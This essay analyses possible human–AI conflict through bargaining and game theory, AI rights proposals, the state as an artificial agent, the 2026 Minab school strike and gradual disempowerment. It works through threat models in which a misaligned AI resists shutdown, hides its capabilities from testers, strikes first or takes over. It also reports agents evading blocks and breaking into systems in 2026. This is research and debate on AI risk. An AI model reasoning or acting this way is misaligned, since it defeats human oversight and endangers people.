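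Goldstein argues that the odds of victory would be unusually hard to judge. Nobody can estimate a system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. The two sides have never fought before, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, where there is little history to learn from. Biological weapons would not harm a machine. Developers can't see in detail how their systems reach decisions, and systems often behave differently outside their training conditions. A system that recognises when it is being tested, as recent models often do, could also conceal its strength.

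But a contest that is hard to predict may not lead to disagreement. Two people who know nothing about a boxing match may both give the fighters even odds. Goldstein replies that humans and AI systems may analyse the same evidence in different ways, and that many people would be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI can never be more than a docile tool will put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

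Bluffing makes war harder to avoid. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if both sides know the balance of power, they can divide what is in dispute in proportion to strength, and each will prefer its share to war. If strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side must get a large share to stay peaceful, which gives a weak side a reason to pretend to be strong, and only some risk of war deters it from doing so. Suppose an AI system knew of a flaw in the software that runs a country's power stations. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but engineers would then repair the flaw and the system would lose that strength.

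### Power shifts

War can also break out when both sides agree on their chances of winning. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining strength relative to humanity, so humans would have to renegotiate any deal later from a weaker position.

Suppose humans and AI systems divide one pot worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. War destroys a fifth of each pot, and whoever wins today keeps what remains of both. Humans would win today with probability 0.9, so war now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole first pot now. Later, if the AI systems concede as little as they can, humans will get only what they could expect from fighting then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.8 × (their later chance of winning), so humans do better by going to war now if that chance is below 0.55.

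Now suppose humans expect their chance of winning to fall to 0.3, which makes peace worth 1.24 to them. The AI systems would be willing to promise more. If they gave up all of the first pot and half of the second, humans would have 1.5 and the AI systems 0.5, and both would do better than in a war today. But when the second pot came to be divided, the AI systems would be strong enough to give humans only 0.24 of it. Humans can foresee this, so they attack now. The AI systems can foresee the attack, so they have a reason to strike first or to hide how fast they are improving.

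A state may attack a rising rival before it grows too strong. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the historian who traced the Peloponnesian War to Athens's growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Goldstein's modern example is Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a bomb. He fears sudden shifts in power more than gradual ones, which give the sides time to adjust their deal. AI could cause such sudden shifts, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly when developers train a larger model, and AI systems that improve AI systems could speed up their own progress.

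His argument assumes that better AI strengthens humanity's opponents. But humans also use AI, and if most systems stayed loyal, a jump in capability could improve humanity's chances against the few that didn't. The argument holds only if people expect the new systems to be on the other side, or can't tell which side they would be on.

### Off-switches and self-improvement

Some things are hard to bargain over because whoever gets them becomes stronger in the next round of bargaining. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, which would give whoever held them a decisive military advantage, so neither side could safely let the other have them. Goldstein thinks that humans and AI systems would face this problem over the two issues that matter most to them. An AI system would become easier to defeat if it accepted an off-switch, and harder to defeat if humans let it improve itself. Even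 allowing a little improvement would concede a little power.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when the risk of being shut down would lead a misaligned AI system to fight humans. In one example, the system earns the same reward in every period, values each period's reward at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period. Cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward to the system, while taking over is worth 99 periods minus its losses from the fight. It therefore fights unless those losses would be about 49 periods of reward or more.

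That result depends on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing, even an attempt that involves no other losses is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above about 51%. The chance of shutdown matters even more. If it falls to 0.1% per period, cooperation is worth about 91 periods, so the system would need a 92% chance of success. Humans could therefore make peace much more attractive by promising to use the switch very rarely. But the system would have to believe them, and they would give up much of the protection the switch was meant to provide.

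Humans and AI systems might be able to avoid war by bargaining in small steps. Baliga and Sjöström discuss a government that must decide whether to buy off rebels who will spend the money on weapons. They name the danger after King Ethelred, who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to come back for more. If the rebels' strength grows smoothly with their wealth, and they can commit to peace for short periods, a series of short deals may still avoid war. Humans could similarly permit AI systems one modest improvement at a time and check the results before permitting another. This would fail if an improvement that seemed modest turned out to be enormous, which is the case that worries Goldstein most.

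### Keeping a war limited

A war between humans and AI systems wouldn't have to end the world. Both sides survive most wars, partly because they accept limits on where they fight, which weapons they use and whom they kill. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating but each wants to cooperate only if the other will.

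| | They fight a total war | They fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| You fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| You fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Let q be the probability that the other side shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 0.4q to you, and total war is worth 0.1(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.1 + 0.2q. Restraint is better only if q is above 0.5, so both sides will show restraint only if each thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

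In human wars, that confidence often comes from what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, solutions that stand out so much that each side expects the other to choose them. If you ask people to name the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to say 1. Armies similarly stop at rivers and coastlines, and they treat nuclear weapons as different from conventional ones even when a small nuclear weapon would do less damage than a large conventional raid. Limits work best if they apply to both sides, so that a government that spares enemy cities can hope the enemy will spare its own.

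Goldstein fears that AI systems would have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in a war. Any copy of a general-purpose system might be able to fight, and distance would protect nobody. Some of the AI systems' data centres might be inside human cities, where humans couldn't attack them without killing their own people. Tit for tat, treating others as they have treated you, is hard to follow when you can't do anything to the enemy that resembles what it did to you.

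The claim that humans and AI systems would lack focal points for limiting a war seems overstated. An AI system that needs electricity and chips would need power stations and factories protected, and humans need the power stations too. Both sides could understand the rule "We will leave the grid alone if you do." But neither would have any record of the other keeping such a rule, and given the payoffs, each would have to believe from the start that the other was more likely than not to show restraint. Goldstein counts missing focal points among the causes of war, although they are a better explanation of why a war would escalate. They therefore matter to the question of extinction, since even a very destructive limited war would leave survivors.

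### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein wants better measurement of AI capabilities, especially those relevant to war, along with research into how AI systems make decisions and war games that include them. These measures would reduce the danger that both sides expect to win. They would help less with power shifts and could even make them more dangerous. In the two-pot illustration, humans attack because they know how weak they will become. They would not have attacked if they had wrongly expected their chance of winning to stay at 60%.

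He also proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. Of his proposals, this one fits the model best, because a side that isn't becoming relatively weaker has no reason to attack early. It works only if people adopt it before AI systems are strong enough to resist and rival governments and companies all comply.

Goldstein's boldest proposal is to admit AI systems to democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Political scientists have found that democracies almost never fight one another, and a state with borders would supply some of the missing focal points. But the democracies in that research all had human voters, whereas an AI voter could make a million copies of itself before an election. Goldstein also recommends building AI systems in many different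 designs, with loyalties to different countries, so that they find it hard to act together against humanity. A separate state would work against this by teaching them to act together.

### Rights for the sake of human safety

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is more modest. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. Their argument is entirely about human safety and doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious or deserving anything.

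Salib and Goldstein begin with a harsher game than Hobbes's. If humans and AI systems leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Salib and Goldstein choose partly because it is the hardest case to solve. Threats of punishment don't help, since an AI system that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

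A bare right not to be deleted does little better. Suppose that under this right, when humans exploit an AI system that obeys them, they get 3,500 and it gets 1,500. The system now prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But if a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans and an obedient AI system have only 3,999 to divide. The system must get more than 1,000 to stay peaceful, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Those shares add up to more than 4,000, so no division can satisfy both. Humans also give something up whenever they respect the right, so an AI system would doubt that they would go on respecting it.

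Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a surprise attack. Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but they couldn't enforce a treaty against exterminating humanity, since a successful breach would leave no courts.

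The calculation leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before because it comes later, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better however long trade might continue. The figures are schematic, but they show that trade brings peace only if it is valuable enough compared with what an attacker could seize, and only if both sides are patient.

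Even patient traders could end up fighting, because trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side should cooperate only if the other is likely enough to do the same. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Peace therefore requires less trust when there is more to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, as a sacrifice that shows humans intend to cooperate.

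They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about people, though Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war. It may not apply to AI systems, which, unlike either side in these cases, could hope to replace the other side's workers with copies of themselves.

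Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that AI systems could still need human workers. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system that is better than people at everything might hire them to maintain its servers if it was short of chips, which people don't need to live. The argument would fail if the system was short of energy, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

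They also describe a case in which their proposal would increase the danger. An AI system of moderate power might use its rights to gain so much power that it could defeat humanity at little loss to itself and no longer needed human workers. Rights would then have delayed the war until humans were certain to lose it. They would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves, or to keep their activities private, and would punish them severely for secretly gaining power. They conclude that rights are still more likely to help than to harm, since without them a system of moderate power would attack anyway. That inference relies heavily on the prisoner's dilemma. If Hobbes was right that most parties would prefer peace, or if most AI systems turn out to have harmless goals, war is far from certain even without rights, and giving AI systems wealth could create a new danger.

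Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that humans could revoke the rights if AI systems did something frightening, but the rights bring peace only if AI systems trust humans not to revoke them. Both can be true if humans would revoke the rights only after an attack. That would rule out shutting down a system merely because it had become suspiciously capable, which is when a cautious government would most want to do it.

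### Whether AI systems could act as one side

All these models treat "the AI systems" as a single party. Real systems come from competing companies and have different tasks. It isn't obvious that a coding assistant and a trading program would share any purpose, and without a shared purpose AI systems couldn't act as one side in a war.

Goldstein answers that AI systems might develop collective institutions step by step. They could begin with strikes against the companies that employ them, then pool money and hold online polls, and eventually pay for their own police forces. They could also fight without a government, as guerrillas do in civil wars. Salib and Goldstein add that the first AGI might consist of millions of copies with identical goals, which could behave much like one agent. The messages that OpenAI's agents passed between test runs in 2026 show that some coordination is already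 possible, but they show nothing like a common political purpose.

The objection that AI systems may not be united still weakens the prediction of a war between humans and AI systems. Humans aren't united either, and some would probably support the AI systems out of sympathy or for profit. A conflict might set one alliance of people and machines against another. But disunity among AI systems also makes peace harder to negotiate. Someone has to sign the deal and make the others keep it, and a company might replace the system that signed it with a new version a few months later.

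### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human power because a much stronger one would have no need to bargain with humans, just as people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. Salib and Goldstein accept the same limit. They write that "[w]e are dead either way" if the first AI systems that humans consider for rights are already overwhelmingly powerful.

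The bargaining model leads to a slightly different conclusion. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the pot, both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but those deals would leave humans with only between 1% and 2% of the pot. Humans wouldn't necessarily die, but they would have to live on a share small enough that the AI system would rather concede it than fight for it.

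Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, which for humans could be less than they had before AI existed. In his model, an AI system that doesn't care about humans leaves them as well off as before only while they have leverage, either because it depends on what they supply or because they can inflict losses that are large compared with what it can produce. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI improves. If he is right, humanity could avoid war entirely and still suffer an existential catastrophe by agreeing to a series of bad bargains.

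Mohseni also mentions an opposing argument from the writer Barnett, that an AI system which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. This holds if the system's only reason to harm humans was the risk of being shut down, because that risk would be gone. The argument is weaker if the system's goals include acquiring the land and energy that people use.

Salib and Goldstein expect the period of rough equality to last a long time, because an AI system could ignore the harm of war only if it could win quickly, with few losses, and before humans could destroy what it wanted. They suggest a device that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if AI systems took over. An AI system that first had to build its own industry would need even longer to reach the point where it could ignore that harm. Even so, a sudden jump in capability could end the period before either side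 had learned to keep a bargain.

### Shared values

If AI systems shared people's goals, the two would have little to fight over. Saklakov finds that a system whose goals heavily penalise harm to humans has no reason to attack them, however likely they are to shut it down. Critics can fairly say that effort should go into giving AI systems such goals, and that treaties with hostile systems are a poor substitute.

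Even partial concern for humans would make war much easier to avoid. Suppose A in the earlier case is an AI system. It thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and so demands 0.64, while the human side will concede at most 0.44. If the AI system values resources in human hands half as much as its own, war becomes less attractive to it, because war destroys things that people would have enjoyed, and it loses less by leaving resources to humans in a deal. The least it will accept falls to exactly 0.44, so a deal becomes possible even though the two sides still disagree about the odds.

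Mohseni is less encouraging about the long run. If an AI system always wants more resources, and values them more as it becomes more capable, the level of concern for humans needed to keep them as well off as before approaches complete agreement with human values. Developers can't yet make AI systems even ordinarily reliable, as the tests of 2026 showed.

People would also have to be able to recognise a friendly system. In Hobbes's account, the peaceful majority fights because nobody can tell the peaceful from the wicked. People who couldn't tell a loyal AI system from a treacherous one would have the same reason to attack both. If the loyal system accepted shutdown, people would lose something useful, but there would be no war. If it resisted because it believed it could help people more by staying on, they couldn't distinguish it from an enemy.

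## AI compared with states, corporations and markets

Hobbes wanted frightened people to end the state of nature by creating a state more powerful than any human being, which would force them to keep their agreements. If a state is an artificial agent with superhuman powers, people have lived with such agents for centuries, and we may learn something about AI by studying why they survived.

### Hobbes's artificial person

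At the start of *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks why we should not say that machines that move themselves by springs and wheels have an artificial life. He then calls the state an "artificial man", larger and stronger than the natural men it protects.

Later chapters of Leviathan explain how people make a state. Hobbes distinguishes the actor, who speaks or acts, from the author, who owns what the actor does. If a landlord sends an agent to sign a lease, the agent is the actor, the landlord is the author, and the signature binds the landlord. A crowd can't sign a lease or declare war like this, because its members want different things. It becomes a single person when each member agrees with every other to authorise the same representative, a monarch or an assembly. The representative's decisions count as every member's own, even if some members hate them. The members don't have to agree about policy,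 because their unity comes entirely from having one representative.

An artificial person doesn't need a mind. The term now usually means a body, such as a state or corporation, that consists of people and rules but acts and owns property in its own name, though Hobbes used it for the representative. He notes that a bridge can't authorise anybody, but its owners can authorise an overseer to act on its behalf and pay for its upkeep. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, and a legislature could use the same device to allow this without deciding whether the systems think.

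### Runciman's handover

The political theorist David Runciman takes Hobbes's comparison with machines literally. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis about his book *The Handover* (2023), he calls the state a robot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States and corporations are artificial decision-makers. People supply votes, money and orders, and procedures turn these into decisions that perhaps nobody in the room wanted.
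2. They outlive their members and can do things that no individual can.
3. People handed many of their most important decisions to them long before anyone built a computer.
4. The technologies that could end the world, including AI, are in their hands.
5. So if AI destroys us, it will be because we lost control of states and corporations.

Amazon is one of Runciman's examples of the second step. The idea of selling books by post is about a century old, and Jeff Bezos became powerful by building a company that could do it on an enormous scale. Someone with a brilliant idea but no company would not gain that kind of power. Yet even the largest companies lack an army and a currency. When Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, planned a currency called Libra, the US Treasury blocked it.

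Runciman thinks these robots have made people safer and much richer, although they have also fought the worst wars in history and are capable of genocide. He worries about what they will do with AI, and most of all about nuclear weapons. A president who orders a nuclear strike kills nobody unless a large bureaucracy is ready to carry out the order.

He also explains why states might remove people from that bureaucracy. In a game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel will win if the other driver sees it in time and still has a wheel. A government in a crisis over Taiwan might similarly want its rival to believe that a machine without qualms will launch the missiles. If both governments hand the launch decision to machines, neither can back down, and the crisis could end in nuclear war even if the machines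 obey their orders.

The last step of the argument claims too much. Runciman gives good reasons to study the owners of AI, but they don't make it less important to study the AI itself. If a zoo's owners skimp on fences and a tiger gets out, the owners are to blame, but the town still has to deal with the tiger. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which OpenAI plainly had not wanted.

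### Large models as a social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also compare AI with states and markets in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, but draw almost the opposite lesson. They see a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, as a new way for people to use information that other people produced. If you ask a chatbot to help with a job application, you are really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters helped to train it, and with the workers who rated its answers.

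Markets and bureaucracies also put scattered knowledge to use by simplifying it. A baker can decide how much wheat to buy from its price alone, without knowing whether a drought or a war made it expensive. Two of the article's authors, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, call such a simplified summary of a complex reality a "coarse-graining". Gross domestic product and census categories are examples. They argue that a large model is also a coarse-graining, made from an enormous body of text.

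Every coarse-graining leaves something out, and the omission can be deadly. In Farrell and Shalizi's example, provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Developers train large models to do well on average, so these models do worst in situations that were rare in their training data, and they may give no sign that anything is wrong.

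If this is the right way to think about large models, asking what they want is a category error, like asking what a library wants. Farrell and colleagues say people make this mistake easily because they are used to learning from stories about imaginary characters. Farrell and colleagues count chatbots as successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and think we talk about states and markets as agents for similar reasons. Their criticism therefore applies to Runciman's robots as well as to superintelligence.

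Farrell and Shalizi think markets and bureaucracies can do harm. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes Shalizi's description of them as vast, inhuman systems with an implacable "drive" to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. AI engineers like to compare language models to shoggoths, the shapeless servants in a story by H. P. Lovecraft that rebel against their masters. Farrell and Shalizi reply that we have lived among shoggoths for centuries, and that bureaucracy is one of them.

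### Three hard cases

Whether this disagreement is about facts or words depends on how we define an agent. Farrell and colleagues set a high standard, under which an intelligent agent perceives and acts on a changing world, builds and revises models of it, and designs new goals. By a lower standard, an agent only has to steer towards some result and find another way when something blocks it. The argument that AI could destroy humanity requires only the lower standard, since a system that keeps pursuing a goal someone else gave it can be dangerous enough.

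Ordinary voting can lead a corporation to pursue profit against the wishes of everyone who runs it. Suppose a company's policy is to launch any product that is profitable, safe and legal, and its three directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Profitable? | Safe? | Legal? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
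| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the policy |

A company can launch a product that all three of its directors oppose, an example of what philosophers call the discursive dilemma. This gives some support to the idea that a corporation's decisions are its own, because they match no director's opinion. A corporation also meets the lower standard of agency. If the government bans one profitable chemical, for example, the company will look for another. It arguably meets the higher standard too, but only by relying on its staff to perceive and think. If the directors notice that the company's decision contradicts their views, they can change the policy the same day.

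A market crash that nobody intended is different. Suppose an investment fund owns shares worth 100 and owes 90, so its capital is 10, and its lenders won't let it hold more than ten times its capital. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth 99 and the fund's capital is 9. It may now hold only 90, so it has to sell shares worth 9, about a tenth of what it owns. If many funds are in the same position, their sales push the price down again and force them to sell even more, so they ruin one another even though each is following a sensible rule.

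Nothing in a market steers it towards a crash, so if the exchange halts trading, nothing in it seeks another way to collapse. Farrell and colleagues are clearly right about this case, which shows that great damage doesn't require an agent. They trace the 2008 financial crisis partly to coarse-graining, in which central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables. Those variables looked stable, and the banks gave little attention to the housing market while trouble built up there.

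The hardest case for them is an AI agent that carries out a long task alone. Asked to repair a large program, it reads the code, tests an idea about what is wrong, and tries another if the first was mistaken, perhaps for hours. When something blocks it, it often finds a way round, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. Such an agent easily meets the lower standard and much of the higher one.

Farrell and colleagues could answer that they were discussing large models, not the agents built around them. The distinction is real. A book of chess openings doesn't play chess, but a robot that looks up each position in the book and moves the pieces does. However, this is a weak answer to the worry about AI, because companies now sell agents. Developers also train models by rewarding success at tasks, so describing a model as a summary of what people have written is no longer enough.

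Farrell and colleagues accepted in March 2025 that an artificial system might one day have the abilities of an intelligent agent, but thought all such systems were still very far from that. This assessment is now badly out of date. Farrell and Shalizi have since cited research suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason. If so, an agent may be bad at carrying out a long-term conspiracy. But AI agents have still managed to finish long software tasks.

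There is little sign that AI agents choose their own ultimate aims. People or companies assign the task, and the agent works out only the intermediate steps. That is a good reason to doubt that agents are secretly resentful and long for freedom. But it offers limited reassurance, because the misbehaviour seen so far occurred in those intermediate steps.

The claim about social technology also holds, because it does not depend on the claim about agency. A corporation is a way of organising people and, by the lower standard, an agent, and an AI system can be both too. Farrell and Shalizi are most convincing when they explain what happens as AI becomes part of a bureaucracy, as it did in the most disputed military strike of 2026.

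### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the United Nations counted 157 dead. KEYT reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had done it, and said more recently that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once been part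 of the naval base next door. The Pentagon says it is still investigating. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

The fullest account of how it happened comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unpublished review, as summarised by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Builders seem to have finished walling the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The site went into Maven, Palantir's AI-powered targeting platform, labelled as a military facility, and came out as a recommended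 target for the first day. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why.

The officials also blamed the pace of the strikes and a lack of staff. American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team looked at the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that three sources described a more deliberate failure to CNN. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different system from Maven, or if some users saw them and others didn't.

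Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. After the strike it added features that look for inconsistencies in the data, according to a person familiar with the work. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking despite knowing of a substantial risk that the target was civilian. David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

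Baker (2026) argues in *Kill Chain* that the public debate about AI, much of which concerned whether Anthropic's Claude had chosen the school, was a distraction. He says that the parts of Maven that detect targets are older kinds of software, and that language models were added late to summarise documents and answer queries. In his view, Maven turned a bureaucracy into code and left out the meetings and arguments in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. He argues that specific people decided to do this, and that calling the result an "AI problem" helps them avoid responsibility.

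Hobbes's question of who authorised an act is more useful here than the question of what caused it. Maven was one cause among several, but it had no authority of its own. If officers approved the strike in the course of their duties, it was an act of the United States, whichever program drew up the list, and the United States, as an artificial person, owes the families an answer. A state can pay compensation but can't go to prison, so somebody also has to establish which human beings are answerable, including who shortened the checks and who ignored the warnings. Palantir's later changes suggest that software could have checked for such errors earlier. Whether the company had a duty to provide this depends on what it had promised, which the public evidence doesn't show.

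The strike supports Runciman's belief that a state can do terrible things with software that obeys it. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports former officials saying that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. The strike also supports Farrell and Shalizi, since the fatal coarse-graining was a label in a database. But it provides almost no evidence about AI that acts alone. States have also made this kind of mistake without Maven. Lawfare cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

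### What the human members contribute

Some people find the comparison with states and corporations reassuring. They argue that these are superhuman artificial agents and we have survived them, so we will probably survive AI too. The argument is only as strong as AI's resemblance to states and corporations in the features that have allowed us to survive them.

The most important factor is probably that states and corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate. A government that wants to massacre its citizens needs soldiers who will shoot, and a company needs staff who will come to work. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman compares this to being fired by ChatGPT, because the organisation's odd structure mattered more than Altman's fame. But Altman returned within days because nearly all of the staff threatened to leave.

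Human members also slow things down. Baker describes a study of the American-led command centre during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers, who ran some of the shifts, worked under stricter rules and thought longer before approving strikes. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. The study can't show whether the officers or the rules explain this, but either way people were using time that a faster system would have removed. In later exercises with Maven, 20 soldiers did an amount of work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003.

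If 20 people handle each target file and each has an independent 10% chance of spotting a serious error, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 88%. With only two people, it is 19%. Real checkers, however, are seldom independent. Before NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, several reviews had approved the target, but each relied on the one before. On the night of the bombing, an analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts, but the strike went ahead.

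Human members are therefore an unreliable safeguard. States have committed genocide with plenty of willing helpers, so not everyone survived these first superhuman agents. Human members have provided some chance of refusal and a shared interest in not destroying everyone, since they would die too.

AI systems share this dependence only in part. They still rely on human workers, who could stop them by refusing to work. But an AI agent doesn't need anyone's consent to take its next step, and none of its copies would have a personal reason to refuse, such as having children at the school. In another respect AI is easier to control than a state such as the United States, because a company can switch off its servers. That is a good reason to preserve the ability to shut AI down, though it doesn't come from our experience with states, which can't be switched off.

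Societies also had time to bring earlier social technologies under control. Farrell and colleagues point out that people had to work for the institutions that did this, such as libel law for printing and deposit insurance for banks, and that those institutions needed constant revision. If AI systems improve much faster than legislatures can act, we can't count on having the same time to adapt. AI may also make older agents, such as states, more dangerous. A state that replaced its soldiers and clerks with obedient software would keep all its powers without depending on people who could refuse its orders.

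## Losing control of society without a sudden disaster

A state that can replace its soldiers and clerks with software is one case of a wider worry. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its own affairs even if no AI system ever rebels and no laboratory makes a sudden breakthrough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

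1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work.
2. AI will become able to do nearly all of that work.
3. Competition will reward firms and governments that replace people, and those that refuse will lose ground.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
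5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state will make one another worse.
6. Eventually people will be unable to win their influence back.

The second half of the first premise is the most important claim. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and they don't have to care about you. You have money mostly because you work. If AI does the work, people stop earning wages, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want.

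Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly why states came to offer schooling and the vote. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens, so their citizens have less say. Profits from AI could make every government less dependent on its citizens in the same way.

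The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, because ideas needed people to spread them. Machines that write and repeat ideas could keep a harmful one going. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. So a pattern of behavior can spread partly through machines, though this one did little harm.

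Competition can shift economic power to firms run by AI without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 5%. After 30 years the first is about four times as large as the second, even if everyone at the second firm still thinks they made the right choice.

An obvious objection to the fifth premise is that one institution can correct another. If wages disappear, for example, the state can tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this only moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens who live on state payments lose the leverage they had as taxpayers and the state gains leverage over them.

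People might not notice the decline, because they could be getting richer. If the economy grows tenfold while people's share of income falls from 90% to 20%, their income still more than doubles. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people would struggle to meet even their basic needs.

### Slow causes with a sudden end

The "accumulative" route that Kasirzadeh describes is also slow, but it ends in collapse. She contrasts it with "decisive" existential risk, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt, overwhelming event. In her example of the accumulative route, set in 2035, fake videos are nearly impossible to tell from real ones, criminals break into networked household devices, constant surveillance has destroyed trust, and AI-designed financial products have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits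 power grids on three continents, and a society that might once have recovered falls apart.

The two slow routes need different defences. Spare transformers and stored seed would help a society recover from Kasirzadeh's blackout, but they would not help against an economy that runs perfectly well without people.

Both accounts may make the loss of control look too smooth. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People who see their position weakening tend to fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and that Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules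 on its use. Countries also regulate AI differently, so a loss of influence in one need not spread to all.

The machine-breakers lost, however, and today's workers would be relying on strikes, which work only while someone needs their labour. AI could remove that need. Resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it would have to succeed before that happens.

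### What economic figures can settle

If AI is already replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of income should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% of US output for over a century. Many economists find that it has declined since about 2000, but the decline began well before the recent advances in AI. It can also fall for other reasons, such as higher profits in industries with little competition.

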